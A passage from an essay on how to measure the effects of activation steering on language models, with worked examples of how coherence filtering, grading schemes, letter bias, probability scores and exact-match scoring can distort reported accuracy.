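Other teams filter whole steering settings. Hundia and colleagues accepted a layer and strength only if more than 28 of 32 responses were fluent. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used the highest strength that kept incoherence at or below 10%. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) required an average fluency of at least 1 on a scale from 0 to 2.

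Filtering settings is safer than filtering answers, because every answer at an accepted setting stays in the results. But average coherence is a weak standard. If half the answers score 2 and the other half are gibberish that scores 0, the average is still 1. Comparisons at matched coherence have the same problem. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), for example, compares steering methods at an average coherence of 80 out of 100. One method could reach that average by slightly damaging every answer, and another by ruining a fifth of them.

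### Why the surviving answers mislead

Suppose a team asks 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. The unsteered model gets 90% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones right, so its accuracy is 55%. Steering makes 30 of the hard answers incoherent, including 6 that would have been correct, and changes nothing else.

After the filter removes those 30 answers, 50 easy and 20 hard ones remain. The model got 45 of the easy ones and 4 of the hard ones right, so its accuracy is 49 out of 70, or 70%. Steering seems to have raised accuracy by 15 percentage points, although it corrected no wrong answers and destroyed 6 correct ones. Over all 100 questions, accuracy fell from 55% to 49%.

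A perfect judge of correctness would report the same false gain, because the bias comes from which answers reach the judge. Medical researchers face this problem when they measure quality of life only among surviving patients, since a drug that killed the sickest patients could appear to improve the average.

Real coherence filters are likely to make accuracy look too high. Sprejer and colleagues found that less coherent responses were less often correct, so discarding them would tend to raise the accuracy of the rest.

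### What to do with the broken answers

The table shows how the treatment of the 30 incoherent answers changes the result.

| Treatment | Unsteered accuracy | Steered accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 55% | 70% | +15 |
| Count them as incorrect | 55% | 49% | −6 |
| Compare only the 70 questions with coherent answers in both arms | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Assume they would have matched the other hard answers | 55% | 55% | 0 |

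Counting incoherent answers as incorrect shows how often a user would get a usable correct answer. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, measured harmful answers similarly, dividing the number that were both harmful and coherent by the total number of prompts. This rate rose with steering strength and then fell as the text degenerated, so a low rate could mean that the model was harmless or that its output was broken. Likewise, the 49% in the example does not show whether the model gave wrong answers or unreadable ones.

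This treatment also assumes that an incoherent answer contains no correct fact, but about a third of the least coherent responses that Sprejer and colleagues collected still gave the right option.

Reporting incoherence as a separate outcome avoids both problems. The unsteered arm is then 55% correct and 45% incorrect, and the steered arm is 49% correct, 21% incorrect and 30% incoherent. Readers can see that steering produces fewer correct answers and more incoherent ones, and they can calculate any of the other figures for the full set of questions.

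Comparing steered and unsteered answers to the same questions shows only whether steering changed accuracy where the text stayed intact. A steering team can see both answers to every question, whereas researchers in most medical trials see each patient under only one treatment. But if the model picks its words at random, an answer may stay intact by luck, so the team would need several samples per question to find out which questions reliably get intact answers.

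The comparison also leaves out the 30 questions on which steering did the most damage, and any claim about those needs an assumption. Overall accuracy would be 49% if coherent answers to them would all have been wrong, and 79% if they would all have been right. The 55% in the last row assumes that steering broke answers to hard questions regardless of whether they were correct. That assumption is true by construction here, but a real team would have to defend it.

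### Correct, incorrect and not attempted

A similar problem arises when the steered model declines to answer. If it had answered "I don't know" to those 30 hard questions, it would have been right on 70% of the questions it attempted and 49% of all questions. Unlike gibberish, a refusal may be an improvement, since 24 of the 30 answers would have been wrong.

Three-way grading makes this trade visible by labelling each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the cost of a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer loses $w$ points, the two arms score

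$$55 - 45w \quad \text{and} \quad 49 - 21w$$

The steered model does better when $w$ is above 0.25. A single accuracy figure doesn't show that the result depends on the choice of $w$. Neither does accuracy among attempted questions, which a model can raise by answering only the easiest ones.

Judges need a separate label for broken text. The grading prompt in *Cortex* puts answers too vague to make a factual claim in the same category as refusals, so a damaged model could look cautious. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) separates broken text from refusals when it grades behaviour. Its judge can give a score or signal a refusal, and if the judge puts less than 25% probability on these two options combined, the study excludes the response from the main analysis and reports it separately.

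Adding labels does not make the judge more accurate. With three labels, the judge can make six kinds of mistake, such as marking a hedged correct answer as not attempted, and steering can change how often each occurs.

### Multiple choice measures a different task

Multiple-choice scoring shows whether a model chooses the true option over the false ones offered. It needs no judge, and every question gets a result if the researcher reads the choice from the probabilities of the option letters. But it can't detect false statements the model would add in free text, or show whether the model could produce the fact without seeing it.

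In Sprejer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini also scored how well responses showed the requested style. The table shows those scores alongside accuracy for the smaller Llama model.

| Method | Judged behaviour (maximum 5) | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 2.78 | 64.1% |
| Style requested in the prompt | 2.98 | 66.2% |
| Steered | 3.34 | 46.3% |
| Steered, with the style also requested | 3.86 | 52.9% |

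Someone choosing by judged behaviour alone would pick the combination in the last row, which lowered accuracy by 11 points. GPT-4o-mini did not grade accuracy, so its bias cannot explain the drop. Missing answer tags could explain part of it, and reporting the share of responses without tags in each arm would help distinguish formatting failures from a loss of knowledge.

Steering can also change which letter a model favours without changing how it rates the answers themselves. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* with questions about whether behaviour is taboo, normal or expected. They built each vector with those options labelled A, B and C in that order, then reassigned the letters without changing the vector.

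With the original letters, steering raised the log-probability of the target option by 4.63 relative to the option it steered away from. Under the five new letter assignments, it still favoured the original target letter, by 3.00 to 4.13. Its effect on the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18, and in two of the five cases it pushed the model away from that meaning.

The result did not hold on a dataset of moral judgements, where steering followed an option's meaning more than its letter. Neither dataset tests factual knowledge, but a truthfulness vector built from lettered options could also follow the letter more than the meaning. Researchers can guard against this by making each letter correct equally often in the examples used to build the vector, then testing the vector with the letters reassigned.

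### Probabilities can hide what the model would write

Some researchers measure the probability of an answer directly, which can reveal a small shift before any written answer changes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses a difference in log-probabilities as its main outcome because of its judge's limits.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) measured behaviour on two-option questions by dividing the probability of the target option by the combined probability of both options. This calculation ignores everything else the model might write. Suppose an unsteered model gives the right and wrong letters a probability of 45% each, for a score of 50%. If steering lowers these probabilities to 6% and 4%, so that the model starts with some other token 90% of the time, the score rises to 60% even though the model is much less likely to give the right letter.

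Conversely, if steering makes a model begin with "Well" or "I think", the probability that it starts with the correct date falls, although it may still give that date three words later. Reporting the total probability of the listed options alongside the score would reveal both problems.

### Matching the reference answer

Exact match marks an answer correct only if it is identical to the reference, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. Substring match requires only that the reference appear somewhere in the answer. Fluency doesn't affect either method, but both are sensitive to wording.

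| Answer | Exact match | Substring match | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1969" | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| "Probably 1969" | Incorrect | Correct | Correct |
| "Nineteen sixty-nine" | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct |
| "Not 1969 but 1971" | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect |

A steering vector that makes a model hedge would lower its exact-match score even if the dates in its answers stayed the same, and one that makes it list several guesses could raise its substring-match score.

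Exact match works better when the prompt keeps answers short. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) used it on trivia questions, with example answers in the prompt and a five-token limit when they tested what each model knew. They checked 40 answers that exact match had marked wrong and found that only one was correct. The 95% confidence interval for the share of answers wrongly rejected in this way runs from about 0.1% to 13% of those marked wrong. The check did not cover wrong answers marked correct, and a steering vector that changes the form of answers would need a separate check.

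*HACK* also shows that a wrong answer does not prove that a model lacks the fact. Even when a model had answered a question correctly in all six attempts, changing the prompt made it answer wrongly 3–14% of the time. For example, one model changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox after it was instructed to be truthful.

Simhi and colleagues then steered the models on trivia questions they had answered wrongly. Steering produced the right answer in 13–21% of cases where the model had earlier shown that it knew the fact, and in 5–7% of cases where it had failed all six attempts. This supports the idea that steering mainly helps a model use what it already knows. A fall in the exact-match score under steering could equally mean that the model has trouble producing a fact it still knows.

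### How model-editing tests overstated success

Model editing changes a model's weights to replace a particular fact. Researchers had reported success rates of about 96%, but *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 38.5% when edited models answered questions freely.

Much of the gap came from teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens as it predicts each token of the answer. For example, one edit taught a model that the photographer Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola. Even if the model would have begun with the wrong first name, it is given "Horacio" before it predicts "Coppola". The tests also cut off each answer at the length of the correct one, so they missed anything the model would have written next.

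Yang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on 3,000 questions, changing one part of the test at a time. The measured success rate, averaged over five editing methods, falls as the changes accumulate.

| Test conditions | Average success |
|---|---|
| Question alone, correct tokens supplied, fixed length, token matching | 97.1% |
| Add task instructions to the prompt | 80.5% |
| Let the model generate its own tokens | 61.3% |
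| Replace token matching with a judge | 54.5% |
| Let the answer end naturally | 34.4% |

In this sequence, supplying the correct tokens inflated success by 19 points and cutting off the answer inflated it by 20. These figures depend on the other conditions. Without task instructions, supplying the tokens added only 4 points and cutting off the answer added 61.

The final rate also depends on how the judge treated extra text. Some models gave the right name and then kept repeating it, while others added a false statement. Marking both as failures makes sense if the whole response has to be usable, but only the false statement is a factual error.

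These numbers don't transfer to steering, because editing changes a model's weights and steering does not, but the flaw in the procedure applies to both. A researcher who calculates the probability of a multi-token reference answer for a steered model also supplies each correct token before calculating the probability of the next, and could therefore mark the model correct for an answer it would never begin to generate.

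Edited models sometimes do better in free generation than in sentence-completion tests. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, asked edited models questions that required combining the new fact with another one. Earlier tests, where models had to complete a sentence with the answer, had suggested that edited models were poor at this. In ordinary chat, where the model could reason before answering, a judge gave one edited version of Qwen3.5-9B 65.8 out of 100 for factuality, compared with 6.4 before the edit.

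### When judged and judge-free results disagree

If judged accuracy and a judge-free measure both rise, the judge's bias toward certain writing styles is unlikely to fully explain the judged gain. But their agreement doesn't validate the size of that gain, because the two measures use different scales and tasks.

The measures may also share a source of error. If a reference answer is out of date, a string match will reject a correct answer, and so will a judge that relies on the reference. Their agreement then shows only that both relied on the same reference.

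Disagreement between the judge and the multiple-choice score is harder to interpret. When Inference-Time Intervention raised judged truthfulness but barely moved the multiple-choice score, the judge may have favoured the steered text, or the model may have made fewer claims. Human grades of the written answers could distinguish between these explanations, but more multiple-choice questions could not.

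Gao and colleagues had such grades when they tested existing vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy on two Llama-2 models. The hallucination vector worked in both multiple-choice and free-text formats. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but no clear effect on free text (−0.13 points, 95% interval −0.54 to 0.18). The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice measure but raised the judged score by 1.11 points.

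The judges' scores on 180 responses correlated at 0.93 with scores from people who did not know which condition each response came from. Large judging errors are therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the two formats, and the vectors probably did have different effects in each. The sample covered every condition, but the correlation was pooled across them, so it could still be high if the judges had a modest bias towards one condition.

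For short factual questions, a team can score the same written answers with both a judge and a string match, so that both methods are compared on the same task. Suppose 5% of unsteered answers and 15% of steered ones pass the judge but fail the string match. Steering may have made the model phrase correct facts differently, or it may have made the judge more lenient. People can find out which by checking those answers against a reliable source.
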